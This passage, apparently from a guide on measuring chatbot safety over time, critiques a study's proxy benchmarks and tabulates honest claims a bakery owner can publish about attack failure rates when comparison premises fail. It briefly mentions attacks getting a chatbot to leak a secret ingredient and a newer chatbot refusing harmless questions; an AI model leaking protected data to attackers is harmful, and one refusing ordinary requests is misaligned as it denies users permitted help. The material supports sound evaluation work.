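The main weakness is that the scores measure safety only indirectly. The safety benchmarks, which Fan and colleagues call proxies, use simple questions with labels derived by rule, such as whether the model should refuse a prompt. A model could get better at these questions and still give more harmful answers to real attackers. Fan and colleagues also kept only totals, not the result of each case, so nobody can count how many cases were fixed and how many were broken.

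Fan and colleagues reasonably conclude only that a score applies to the model version tested and that users should retest after each materially new release. The study doesn't support a fixed retesting schedule, and it doesn't cover closed models or ones with more than 12 billion parameters.

### Claims that survive a failed premise

A tester who can't establish all six premises can usually still publish something true and useful. The table gives wording the bakery's owner could use in each case.

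| What went wrong | What she can still report |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know which versions she tested | "The chatbot on our website failed on 10% of these attacks this June and 30% last June. We don't know what the supplier changed." |
| She used different attacks and has no link between them | "Last year's chatbot failed on 30% of last year's attacks. This year's failed on 25% of a new set. These rates don't show whether it became safer." |
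| The supplier withdrew the old version before she wrote the new attacks | "On last year's attacks, the failure rate fell from 30% to 10%. We couldn't test last year's chatbot on the new ones." |
| The new chatbot also refuses harmless questions | "The new chatbot gives away the ingredient less often, but it also answers fewer ordinary questions." |
| The supplier may have trained on her attacks | "The new chatbot resists more of the attacks we published last year. This may not hold for attacks the supplier hasn't seen." |
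| The judge changed, and she didn't save the old replies | "Last year's judge flagged 13.5% of replies and this year's judge flagged 9.9%. The chatbot, the judge or both may have changed." |
| The gap is within the margin of error | "We found no clear change. The results fit anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4." |
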